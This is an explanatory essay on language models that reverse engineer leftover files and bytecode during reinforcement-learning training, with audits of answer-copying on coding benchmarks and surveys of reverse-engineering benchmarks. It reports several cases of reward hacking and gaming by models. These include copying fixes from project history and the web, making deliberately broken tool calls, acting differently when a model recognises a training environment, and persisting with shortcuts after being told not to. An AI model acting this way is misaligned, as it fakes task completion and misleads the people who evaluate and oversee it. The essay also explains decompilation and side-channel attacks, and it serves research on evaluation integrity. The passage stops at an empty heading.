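# Reverse engineering and side-channel skills in language models, and whether they raise security risk

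## Reverse engineering, side channels and training on checkable tasks

*Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding company Cursor (May 2026), reports that the company's language model worked out the format of a leftover cache file during training and found a deleted function's signature in it. In another training task, the model decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct a third-party library's interface.

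Both are examples of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program or file format does from its finished form. Security analysts reverse engineer malicious software because its makers do not provide the source code, and people looking for flaws to attack do much the same with commercial products. Cursor describes such workarounds as an unexpected consequence of training a programming assistant. Whether they matter for computer security depends first on what the techniques involve, and techniques that differ greatly in difficulty are easy to confuse.

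### From source code to binary and back

Programmers write source code, which is text with named variables, comments and recognisable loops. A compiler translates that text into a binary, the form that a machine runs. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of source code in the language C. The example is a function that prepares an "encoder", a record that a program keeps while it writes data into memory. The function takes the encoder, a stretch of memory (the buffer), the buffer's size and some settings, and fills in four fields of the record. One line reads `encoder->end = buffer + size`. Even someone who has never programmed can guess that this line stores where the buffer ends.

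The processor locates a field such as "end" by its distance from the start of the record. The record's first field is a memory address eight bytes long, so the second field begins at byte 8, the third at byte 16 and the fourth at byte 24. The compiler keeps these distances and drops the names. Decompilation reconstructs plausible source code from a binary or from bytecode. A decompiler turns the line above into `*((_QWORD *) (a1 + 8)) = a3 + a2`, which adds the third argument to the second and stores the sum eight bytes past the address given by the first. The arithmetic is right, but nearly everything that told a human what it was for is gone. The decompiled function also returns a value, which the original did not.

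Larger programs lose more information when they are compiled. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that compilers discard comments and much of the information about types (whether eight bytes hold a number, an address or part of a longer record), and reduce loops and conditions to jumps between instructions. Optimisation makes the binary even harder to match to the source, for instance when a compiler copies a short function into every place that uses it. Many different source texts can compile to the same binary, so no decompiler can determine which one the programmer wrote. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of source recovery with language models, describes the practical aim as readable code that behaves in the same way.

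Conventional decompilers use rules to pursue that aim. They split the binary into instructions, translate these into an intermediate language, trace data and control flow through it, and match the result against patterns for loops and types. The rules work well but sometimes produce errors. Dramko and colleagues ran the same 25 functions through four decompilers and counted the expressions whose meaning differed from the original: 2 for Ghidra, 9 for Hex-Rays, 28 for retdec and 52 for angr. The ranking is rough because the sample is small, but the differences are large enough to show that the choice of tool matters.

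A developer can make the analyst's job harder by stripping the binary, which removes the names of functions and variables and the debugging records that tie instructions to lines of source. The instructions stay the same, so the program runs as before, but the analyst has fewer clues to what the code is for. *SK2Decompile* (2025), which presents a decompiler built on a language model, shows a piece of code before and after stripping. The unstripped version has function names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`, from which an analyst can guess that the code deals with deadlocks in a database. The stripped version has only labels such as `sub_FFB80`, generated from memory addresses. Kohli and colleagues tested language-model decompilers on 45,000 samples and found that stripping mainly hurts readability.

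No rule can recover a lost variable name, because a programmer can rename a variable without changing the running code. The name can only be guessed from how the code uses the variable and what programmers usually call such things. Language models have seen a vast amount of ordinary source code, and *Decaf* (2026) describes neural models as well suited to restoring names and to choosing between types that would compile to identical code. This is also a reason to think that practice in ordinary programming might help with binaries. However, Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can produce code that looks flawless but subtly departs from what the binary does, whereas a reverse engineer quoted by Dramko and colleagues trusted Hex-Rays, a rule-based decompiler, because it is "only wrong in specific ways". Accordingly, researchers use the two approaches for different tasks. Of the 394 technical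 studies that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 use machine learning, mainly to recover names, polish decompiler output and translate binaries directly into source code. Rule-based methods still dominate in recovering program structure.

Java is much easier to decompile than C. Its compiler produces bytecode, instructions for a "virtual machine" that another program simulates, and bytecode keeps much of the information that a C binary loses. Dramko and colleagues decompiled 25 functions from real Java projects and found only two of their fifteen kinds of defect. They suspected that bugs in the decompiler caused most of the outright errors. This difference matters for the second Composer episode. A library's interface consists of the names and types that other code uses to call it, and Java bytecode keeps these because the virtual machine needs them to link classes. Recovering an interface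 from bytecode shows that a model can find and use this information, but it is weak evidence that the same model could make sense of a stripped C binary.

### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as running time or the state of a processor cache, that reveals secret data. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists power consumption and electromagnetic emissions among the possible signals, which an attacker observes while the program runs.

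A textbook calculation shows why such signals matter. Suppose a program guards an 8-byte secret and lets an attacker submit guesses. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^8, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible secrets. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take roughly 585 years. Now suppose the program compares the guess with the secret one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to check, because the program goes on to compare the second. If the attacker can detect that difference, they can find the first byte in at most 256 guesses, the second in at most another 256, and so on to the eighth, when the program accepts the guess. The total is at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, because the possibilities for each byte are now added instead of multiplied.

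Real measurements are noisy because other activity on the machine can hide the time taken by a single comparison, so the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the results. Even with a thousand repetitions per guess, the total is only about two million, far fewer than 10^19. The usual fix is to compare all eight bytes every time, so that the running time no longer depends on where the first error is.

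*Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a very similar case on Tenex, an early time-sharing system. Tenex checked passwords character by character and imposed a three-second delay after a wrong one to discourage guessing. The system also notified a user's program of any reference to a page of memory that did not exist, and a user could position the password so that this notice appeared only when the characters so far were correct. The attack relied on this error report, so it did not require measuring time. Lampson says that finding a password of n characters this way takes 64n tries on average, instead of 128^n/2. For eight characters, that means 512 tries instead of about 3.6 × 10^16, and the delays add up to less than half an hour.

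### A cache on disk and a cache in the processor

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. It looks for data there first. If the data are absent (a miss), it fetches them from main memory, which takes longer than finding them in the cache (a hit), and keeps a copy together with data from neighbouring addresses. Programs on the same machine often share a cache, and one program's data can push out another's. A program can therefore learn something about what another program has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025), in *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, give three conditions for such an attack to succeed: changes in the cache must depend on the secret, the attacking and victim programs must share at least one cache,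 and the attacker must be able to infer the changes by monitoring its own part of that cache. They describe the weaknesses they tested for as complicated and not easy to exploit in practice.

The cache that Composer read was a file on disk, and has little in common with this beyond the word "cache". It was left by a type checker, a tool that examines a program without running it and verifies that each function receives the kind of data it expects. Cursor does not name the tool, but mypy, a type checker for Python, creates this kind of file. Mypy checked only about 3,000 lines of code a second, so its original design document proposed saving the results on disk and re-checking only the files that had changed. Mypy now keeps such a cache by default, according to its November release announcement (mypy, 2025). The saved results can include a function's signature, which consists of its name,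 the data it takes and the kind of result it returns. If someone deletes the function but not the cache, the signature remains in the cache file.

How hard such a file is to read depends on its format. The older mypy cache uses JSON, a plain text format that people can read. In September 2025 mypy (2025) introduced an experimental binary format that makes incremental builds up to twice as fast but that users cannot easily inspect. Decoding the binary version takes more work, though anyone can learn how mypy writes the file by reading its public source code.

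The Composer episodes are evidence only about reverse engineering. With both formats, Composer reverse engineered a leftover file, meaning a cache, compiled file or history record that still holds information deleted from the source code. It did not time anything or observe a running program, and none of the conditions for a cache-timing attack applied. A definition of "side channel" broad enough to include any unplanned route by which an answer gets out would cover these episodes, but it would also let success at reading a file count as evidence of skill at timing attacks, which require statistical analysis of noisy measurements and detailed knowledge of the processor.

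### Training on tasks that a program can score

Reinforcement learning probably explains why a coding model would look in a type checker's cache. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. If a program computes the score, for example by running tests, the score is called a verifiable reward. Nobody has to read and grade the attempts, so it is practical to run many of them.

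Cursor describes one way to produce such tasks in bulk. An agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model being trained then has to reimplement the feature, and its reward depends on the tests. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, of this and other kinds, as Composer 2. A complete attempt, or rollout, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the reward applies to the whole attempt.

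A verifiable reward can give partial credit instead of only pass or fail. *SK2Decompile* used such a reward to train the part of its decompiler that recovers program structure. Output that does not compile scores 0. Output that compiles scores 1 plus a fraction, which is the number of placeholders it shares with the reference version divided by the number that occur in either. If the reference has four placeholders and the model reproduces three of them and invents one, the fraction is 3/5 and the reward is 1.6. On one standard set of small programs, this training raised the share of outputs that passed the original tests from 62.6% to 68.8%.

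*SK2Decompile* used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same task against one another. In its basic form, each attempt receives the value (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each passing attempt receives about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the steps of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable. If the model wrote the feature in one passing attempt and copied it from a leftover file in the other, both attempts receive about +1.73 because the calculation uses only the rewards, so training also makes the copying more probable.

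Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task as intended, and deciding what was intended can take judgement. An engineer who lacks the documentation for a library may properly decompile it, and an employer might be pleased. Cursor counts decompiling a library as reward hacking, which makes sense for training because a model that looks up the answer gets no practice in writing the code. The label alone therefore doesn't establish that a model did something a user would object to.

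Developers run these attempts in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that holds a copy of the codebase and the tools the model may use. A sandbox limits what the model can reach outside it, though some allow more internet access than others, and it doesn't remove answers left inside. When Cursor sealed the git history (the stored record of a project's earlier versions) and restricted internet access on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of that drop may come from the loss of legitimate reference material, so copied answers may not account for all of it.

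### Skill, propensity and harm

The question of whether this kind of training raises security risk has three parts, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the others.

One question is whether skills transfer, that is, whether learning one kind of task improves performance on another. Some transfer is plausible, because programming and reverse engineering both involve guessing what unfamiliar code is for. How far skills transfer is less clear, because the tasks vary widely. Java bytecode and type-checking caches are relatively easy to reverse engineer, optimised and stripped binaries are much harder, and timing attacks require different knowledge. Anecdotes from training cannot settle the question, because a model may have had the skill before that training began. Settling it requires testing the same model before and after training, using tasks outside the training set.

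Another part concerns propensity, which is how readily a model uses a technique rather than how well it can use it. Rewarded shortcuts should become more frequent in the sandbox, but it is unclear whether they persist once the model works for customers. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production, where actual customers use it. In the fake environment, it tries tricks to get a better reward. This is reassuring to the extent that the tricks stay in training, but it also makes propensity harder to measure, since most tests take place in artificial environments too and a model that can recognise them may behave differently there than anywhere else.

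The remaining question is whether greater skill or greater propensity increases harm in the world. When an attacker asks a model outright to decompile a program, the model's skill and willingness to comply matter a great deal, while its inclination to cheat on tests matters very little. An agent that breaks into something unasked during an ordinary job needs both the skill and that inclination. In either case, the effect depends on what attackers lacked before and on what defenders gain from the same models, since decompilation helps with analyzing malware as much as with finding flaws. *SK2Decompile* plays down the potential for misuse of its own decompiler on the ground that obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, makes effective decompilation of commercial software infeasible. Its benchmarks cannot support this claim because they consist of ordinary open-source programs, and supporting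 it would require tests on the protected software itself.

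## Reports from training runs: models that recovered deleted code

Cursor built Composer 2.5, like Composer 2 before it, from Kimi K2.5, a general language model with 1.04 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) that the Chinese company Moonshot had published for anyone to download. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way and did not disclose the extra data. So the model had already trained on a great deal of published code and writing about code before Cursor began reinforcement learning.

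### How a deletion task leaks its answer

During reinforcement learning, Composer began solving most of its training problems. The model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, because no attempt scores above the group's average. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as the run went on, which is why it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

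Cursor describes only one method of making such tasks, feature deletion, in which one agent removes a feature and Composer has to rebuild it. The method is attractive because the code is real and a working solution certainly exists. Its weakness is that the solution was on the same disk a moment earlier, so copies can remain. The deleting agent's instructions, as Cursor gives them, concern what the program can still do. A cache file has no effect on that, so an agent could follow the instructions perfectly and leave the cache in place. Answers can also survive in graphics memory.

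Suppose a theatre's booking system, written in Python, has a function `refund_due(booking, cancelled_on, waive_fee)`, which takes a booking, a date and a yes-or-no value and returns an amount of money. The deleting agent removes it, and the task description asks for refunds to work again. The tests call `refund_due` by name, with three arguments in that order, so a model that writes a correct `calculate_refund(booking, date)` fails all of them. The type checker's old cache still lists the function's name, the types of its three arguments and the type of its result, so a model that can read the cache knows exactly what the tests will call. The model still has to write the refund calculation itself, because a type checker needs only the signature to check a function's callers and has no need to save the code inside the function.

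In the Python episode, Composer recovered part of an answer. Cursor does not say whether the task description had already given the signature, which greatly affects how to judge Composer's search for it. In the Java episode, the bytecode that Composer decompiled may have been on the machine for a good reason, since a Java project needs the compiled classes of its libraries to run. Cursor also does not explain why the model lacked the library's interface.

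Cursor found and diagnosed both workarounds with what it calls agentic monitoring tools, which are AI agents that help check what the model did. Cursor had also watched earlier runs. When the Composer 2 team noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, it added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor published no transcripts or rates for Composer 2.5, so readers cannot tell how often the model decoded a cache, whether those rollouts passed, whether the model mentioned the cache in its final message, or how much training had already rewarded the trick when the monitors caught it.

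### Why training reinforces a rare shortcut

Even a very rare trick can spread, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Out of 1,000 attempts at a hard kind of task, 990 are honest and succeed 10% of the time, giving 99 passes. The other 10 use a shortcut and succeed 90% of the time, giving 9 passes. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward is 108/1,000, or 0.108.

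Composer 2's training subtracts the mean reward from each attempt's reward. Unlike the basic form of GRPO, it does not then divide by the standard deviation, because the team found that dividing magnified trivial differences between attempts that were equally correct. A pass therefore counts as 1 − 0.108 = +0.892 and a failure as −0.108, whatever the method. The two methods differ in how often they earn each value:

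- Shortcut: 0.9 × 0.892 − 0.1 × 0.108 = +0.792 per attempt on average.
- Honest work: 0.1 × 0.892 − 0.9 × 0.108 = −0.008 per attempt on average.

The odds of a shortcut start at 1 to 99, and at that point training reinforces each shortcut about a hundred times as strongly as it discourages each honest attempt. If each round of training doubled the odds, shortcuts would outnumber honest attempts after seven rounds. When the two are equally common, the mean reward is 0.5. Honest attempts still succeed as often as before, but their average reward is now 0.4 below the mean, a gap fifty times as large as at the start.

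The pressure comes entirely from the gap between the two success rates. If honest work also succeeded 90% of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage. A developer who makes tasks harder because the model has mastered the easy ones therefore also increases the advantage of shortcuts. If monitors caught half of the shortcut's passes and scored them 0, the shortcut would still average 0.45 per attempt against 0.10 for honest work, and it would keep spreading. Monitors would have to catch more than eight in nine of those passes to give honest work the advantage.

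A real reward has more parts than this. Composer 2's also reflected coding style, communication and the length of the attempt, and each part can have loopholes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two that Composer found when Cursor trained it on sessions with real users. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. A discarded example counts as zero, which is better than the negative value of a failure, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since code it had not written could not lower its score. Cursor fixed the first by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Neither trick takes any knowledge of file formats or binaries, so reward hacking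 is little evidence of security skill unless the particular method requires that skill.

The calculation also depends on the model opening the cache in at least one attempt, because otherwise training has no shortcut to reinforce. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, gave 16 or 128 attempts at the same task as typical numbers. If 1% of attempts use a shortcut, a group of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one that does, and a group of 128 has about a 72% chance.

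This is why some researchers hold that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already reach. The Composer 2 team reports evidence against this, at least for programming. During training, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose. The best score should have stayed flat if the model were only choosing better. Nobody has published the same training curves for Composer's ability to decode files.

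### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

A month after releasing Composer 2.5, Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which estimated how often finished models, rather than a model in training, retrieved answers on a public benchmark. The benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, takes its 731 public tasks from the history of real software projects, so the correct change already exists, usually on the open web. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max, an Anthropic model at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the complete record of each attempt, but not whether it had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the finished fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later versions of the project that remained in the repository's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the answer.

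Cursor then replaced the history with a single snapshot, limited internet access to a list of sites that distribute software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell 20.7 points, to 54.0%.

If 63% of the model's successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes account for about 55 of its original 87.1 points. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so the model must have been able to solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. A separate count at Scale AI, the data company that maintains the benchmark, found a similar proportion. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of these when the site was blocked.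 Models often copy answers they do not need, so copying is good evidence of a propensity to copy but poor evidence that a model could not have solved the task itself.

Composer had the largest loss in Jain's comparison. This could be because its training rewarded finding leftovers, but it could equally be because Composer is weaker at programming and gains more from seeing the answer. Jain does not say how often Composer retrieved an answer.

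These losses also partly reflect flaws in the benchmark that are unrelated to cheating. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the task description never mentions. In one case, the description showed one leading space in a line of output, but the hidden tests required two. A model that follows the description fails such a test unless it copies the original fix. Sealing the environment prevents that copying, which lowers the score even if the model's own code was right.

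Jain also reports that the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point and concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more, though OpenAI's GPT models generally showed smaller losses. A result from another laboratory weakens this contrast between old and new models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing later history alone cut Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by nearly seven points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Jain notes that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in wording.

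Dan and colleagues have since repaired or discarded 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, removed the fixes from the stored history and cut off all network access except the connection to the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so it has little to gain from looking up their answers. It would have more to gain on any harder tasks its developers train it on next.

### Other developers' reports

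Models showed this behaviour before Composer. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that models had found leaked solutions in the data accompanying a task and copied a grader's answers (recounted in Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*).

Like Cursor's report, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin for the AI company Poolside, concerns a model in training. The score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the model had been searching the project's stored history for later changes that matched its task. One excerpt from its attempts shows the model looking for "a reference implementation", finding the commit that made the change and displaying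 it in full.

When the team removed the later history, the model tried to download the project from GitHub. After they blocked GitHub, agents looked in package registries, web archives and other code-hosting sites, not always successfully. Poolside's later *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agent benchmarks the company used were vulnerable to this kind of hacking. After the company patched them, an AI judge and human reviewers found no significant hacking in the final runs.

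Poolside's account is stronger evidence than Cursor's in one respect, because outsiders can read what the model did. It also shows that developers normally discover such behaviour when a score looks too good. A shortcut that raised the score by half a point would probably have gone unnoticed. However, Poolside's model used only searching and copying. Of all these reports, only Cursor's two anecdotes involve decoding a format or decompiling a program.

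### What the Composer anecdotes can establish

If Cursor's account is accurate, a language model worked out, without being asked, that a type checker's cache might hold a deleted signature and how to read it, and also found and decompiled Java bytecode to get a library's interface. A test that instructs a model to decompile a given file would not have shown that the model would think of doing so on its own.

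These episodes do not prove that reinforcement learning created the ability. Manuals, tutorials and forum posts explain how to use decompilers, and the code that writes mypy's cache is public. A model trained on large amounts of such text could know all this before its first rollout. In the Sequoia interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that extra training on code teaches the model about libraries and common patterns, and that reinforcement learning then sharpens what it has learned and teaches it to use its tools. By that account, the model learned about file formats from its training text, and reinforcement learning then trained it to apply that knowledge to a deleted feature. This is plausible, but Cassano was speaking about coding in general, and Cursor has not tested the explanation on these episodes.

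The behaviour may have appeared only because the model attempted more tasks, with its frequency per task unchanged. Cursor writes that the workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model became more adept, but it also gave the model many more opportunities. Suppose that a model decodes a leftover file once in 10,000 attempts, both before and after training. The chance of seeing this at least once is about 10% in 1,000 attempts and about 92% in 25,000. A developer who multiplies the number of tasks by 25 could therefore see the behaviour for the first time even though the model had not changed. Deletion tasks make this more likely still, because they tend to leave such files behind.

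Selection also limits what these reports can show. Cursor chose two examples from an unknown number, presumably because they were striking, and it could report only what its monitors caught. Adams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own AI judges, which look for the kinds of hack the team already knows about. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for reinforcement learning, observes that much of what the field knows about reward hacking comes from reports written after researchers noticed a problem. Such reports can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is, and the absence of a report from another developer is very weak evidence that its models don't do the same.

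Cursor could get better evidence by running the unmodified Kimi K2.5 and several saved versions of Composer on the same deletion tasks, with the same leftover files in place, and counting how often each version looks for the files and how often it succeeds in reading them. If Kimi rarely looked for the files but read them well whenever someone pointed them out, training would have changed the model's propensity to look, not its skill. If Kimi could not read them even then, training would have added the skill. Anthropic has published rates of rule-breaking from the training of its Claude Mythos Preview model, so a developer can release figures of this general kind.

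### Cheating or ordinary resourcefulness

This behavior can also be read more charitably. A programmer who has to restore a lost function should search for traces of it, and doesn't need to work out a bug fix that someone else has already found. Adams and colleagues describe a case they were unwilling to call cheating, in which an agent given an image-rendering problem found a well-known small program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. They point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is a central skill in software engineering.

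If models look up answers because nobody has told them not to, they should stop when told. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA tested this in *Shortcutting the Fix*, using three openly available models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. With the usual instructions and internet access, the models tried at least one shortcut in between 60.7% and 90.1% of attempts. The researchers then told the models to build the solution independently, without using published fixes, later versions in the history, memorised solutions or local caches. The range fell to between 9.8% and 14.2%.

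The results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the three models, separate the wish to look from the chance to look:

| Instruction | Internet access | Attempts with a try at a shortcut | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Yes | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Usual | No | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Independent work | Yes | 13.8% | 76.9% |

With the internet cut off, the models kept trying to find the answer but no longer benefited from it. The instruction stopped most of the attempts, and the score was the same. The charitable reading therefore fits most attempts well: the models had treated finding the answer as a permitted way to do the job, and they changed course once they knew it was not.

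It does not cover the remaining tenth or so, in which the model tried a shortcut that the instruction had expressly excluded. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the AI judges. Under the stricter instruction, the judges agreed with human reviewers in only 77% to 89% of cases, and they also had to decide when a model was writing from memory, which is hard to tell from the outside. But Poolside's experience suggests that not all of these cases are mistakes. Its team plainly told the models not to cheat by copying solutions from the web or the project's history, and the model most prone to hacking cheated less often but did not stop.

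Gui argues the opposite, that models learned to look for answers as a shortcut in training environments that leaked them. Gui gave nine models three tries at each of 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel, in a sandbox with no network and no later project history. Nearly every model still searched for the answers. One reasoned that benchmarks are often made by copying a project at an earlier date and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It searched several places, found nothing, and returned to the task. The models searched mostly on the harder tasks. The only two tasks on which no model searched were trivial, and one of them was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice.

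A model trained by reward in leaky environments would behave like this, and the calculation above gives a reason for the link with difficulty. But people also start looking around when they are stuck, and Gui tested only finished models, so the origin of the habit remains a matter of interpretation. In Gui's sandbox, Opus 4.8 was almost the only model that did not search for answers, and Gui infers that Anthropic has fixed the problem in its recent models. Yet the same model copied fixes from the web in more than half of Jain's recorded attempts. The two studies used different prompts, tools and effort settings, which evidently matter at least as much as the choice of model.

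The charitable reading of Composer's behaviour depends on whether the task description stated the signature that the model recovered from a cache. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, nearly one in five, whose main defect was that the tests required some behaviour, name or file that the instructions never stated. If Cursor's deletion tasks had the same defect, Composer was recovering a requirement it should have been given, and a user might well have thanked it. If the description did state the signature, Composer did not need the cache to find it, and the search is harder to explain as anything but an attempt to find the answer.

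## Benchmarks of reverse engineering

Composer's two finds took only modest reverse engineering. In benchmarks that measure how far the skill extends, researchers give a fully trained model a binary, tell it what to recover and score the result. Because the instructions explicitly ask for reverse engineering, the scores are evidence of how well a model can do it, but not of how likely it is to do it unprompted.

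### Tests that a model can pass from memory

The traditional test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Contestants publish their solutions online, so the flags may end up in models' training data. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checked for memorised answers by giving models only a task's description and asking for the flag. Nobody can work out the flag without the binary, so a correct answer must come from memory. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 2 of 27 tasks from picoCTF, a student competition, and part of the flag for about a quarter of them. On 61 harder tasks from another collection, no model produced an exact flag.

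The researchers also renamed tasks that a model had already solved and ran the model on them again. On the harder collection, Opus 4.7 failed 7.7% of the tasks it had solved before, and GPT-5 failed 30%. Some models may have relied on the names, but the drops probably overstate the effect of renaming because each model had only one attempt at each version. A model that solves a task half the time will fail many such tasks on a second try even without renaming.

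Memorisation is a particular problem for tests of reverse engineering, because a model gains a lot from recognising the program. A model that recognises gzip, a common compression tool, can infer roughly what the main parts must do before analysing any of them. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, says the score in that case "measures memory rather than capability".

The obvious remedy is to write new programs for the test, but experts' time is expensive and earlier attempts were small. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a much larger benchmark, SRE-Bench. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues first posted the paper in August and have since extended it to newer models. Reverse engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the benchmark's 19 programs, which average 16,900 lines of code, and 44 mechanisms that protect them from analysis. By comparison,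 the 12 programs in CrackMeBench, which was also built from scratch, average 36 lines. The SRE-Bench team keeps its programs private and runs other people's models on request. The team includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models score highest.

### Inside SRE-Bench

Sixteen of the programs are network software, games, file compressors and simulated malware, four of each. Spence and colleagues compiled each one in eight ordinary ways by switching three settings on or off: optimisation, stripping, and static linking (which copies the libraries a program uses into its binary). They also made eight protected versions of each, for a total of 256 binaries. Three pieces of device firmware, each compiled at two levels of optimisation, bring the total to 262. Each binary has six tasks that can be graded automatically, for 1,572 tasks in all. Because these tasks come from only 19 programs,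 getting lucky with one program can raise a model's score on many tasks.

The file-format task resembles what Composer did with the type checker's cache, but is much harder. The agent receives a compression program, six archives in the program's own format, and their passwords. The program can compress files but contains no code for opening an archive. The agent must work out from the machine code how the program turns a file into an archive, then write a decoder that recovers the original files.

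For example, suppose a program replaces each run of a repeated letter with a count followed by the letter, so that `aaaab` becomes `4a1b`, and then reverses the result to get `b1a4`. The decoder has to undo the reversal before expanding the counts. An analyst who finds the counting step but misses the reversal understands half the program but still can't recover the original string.

The real program chains altered versions of six common compression methods and adds its own error-correction scheme. It tries several methods on each block of data and keeps the smallest result, so the decoder must handle all of them. It calculates important constants from a secret seed as it runs, so a model cannot recognise a standard method by its characteristic numbers. The later archives use more of these steps, and some contain deliberate damage that the decoder must repair. The grader compares the recovered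 files with the originals byte by byte and gives no credit for a nearly correct file.

Spence and colleagues had agents look for shortcuts in drafts of the tasks. In one draft, the internal name of a hidden feature was still readable in the binary, and an agent found the feature by searching for text, without analysing any code. The team removed the name and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak. Cursor's deletion tasks had the same kind of leak.

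They also tested whether they had needed to write such large programs from scratch. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 three compressors, each compiled in the eight unprotected ways:

| Compressor | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90–1.60 | 5–7 minutes |
| Public gzip, about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19–2.78 | 10–11 minutes |
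| Private, full size | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24–31 | 95–97 minutes |

The first row shows that a program can be completely new to a model and still be too small to test it. The second row suggests that changing 200 lines of a familiar program does little to hide it, though it doesn't prove that memory made the difference. Gzip uses one standard compression method, while the full-size program chains six altered ones, so the gzip variant would probably have been easier even for a model that had never seen gzip. Separating the effects of memory and complexity would require a public and a private program of equal complexity.

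### Public results and the runs nobody could grade

Spence and colleagues tested eight models as ordinary customers get them, with any cyber safeguards switched on. These are classifiers, refusals and access rules that block security requests judged dangerous. Every model used the same simple agent software and standard tools, including the Ghidra decompiler, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks on 82.3% of its graded binaries, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, did not complete all six tasks on any binary.

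These percentages exclude runs that produced nothing to grade, either because the model refused or because it ran out of context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Astra had 81 ungraded runs, largely because of refusals, while Fable had 39 and Sol had 8. Astra would score 56.9% if all its ungraded runs counted as failures and 87.8% if they all counted as successes. The same calculation gives a range of 30.5% to 33.6% for Sol and 22.9% to 37.8% for Fable, so Astra would still lead however the ungraded runs had turned out.

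Astra's exact score is less certain, because the missing runs are far from a random sample. They include all 64 game binaries and all six firmware binaries, so the 82.3% covers only three of the five kinds of program. Games are the hardest kind for Astra. It produced gradable work on most of the simulated malware but none on a dungeon game in which the task was to find hidden jokes.

### Results without safeguards or a budget

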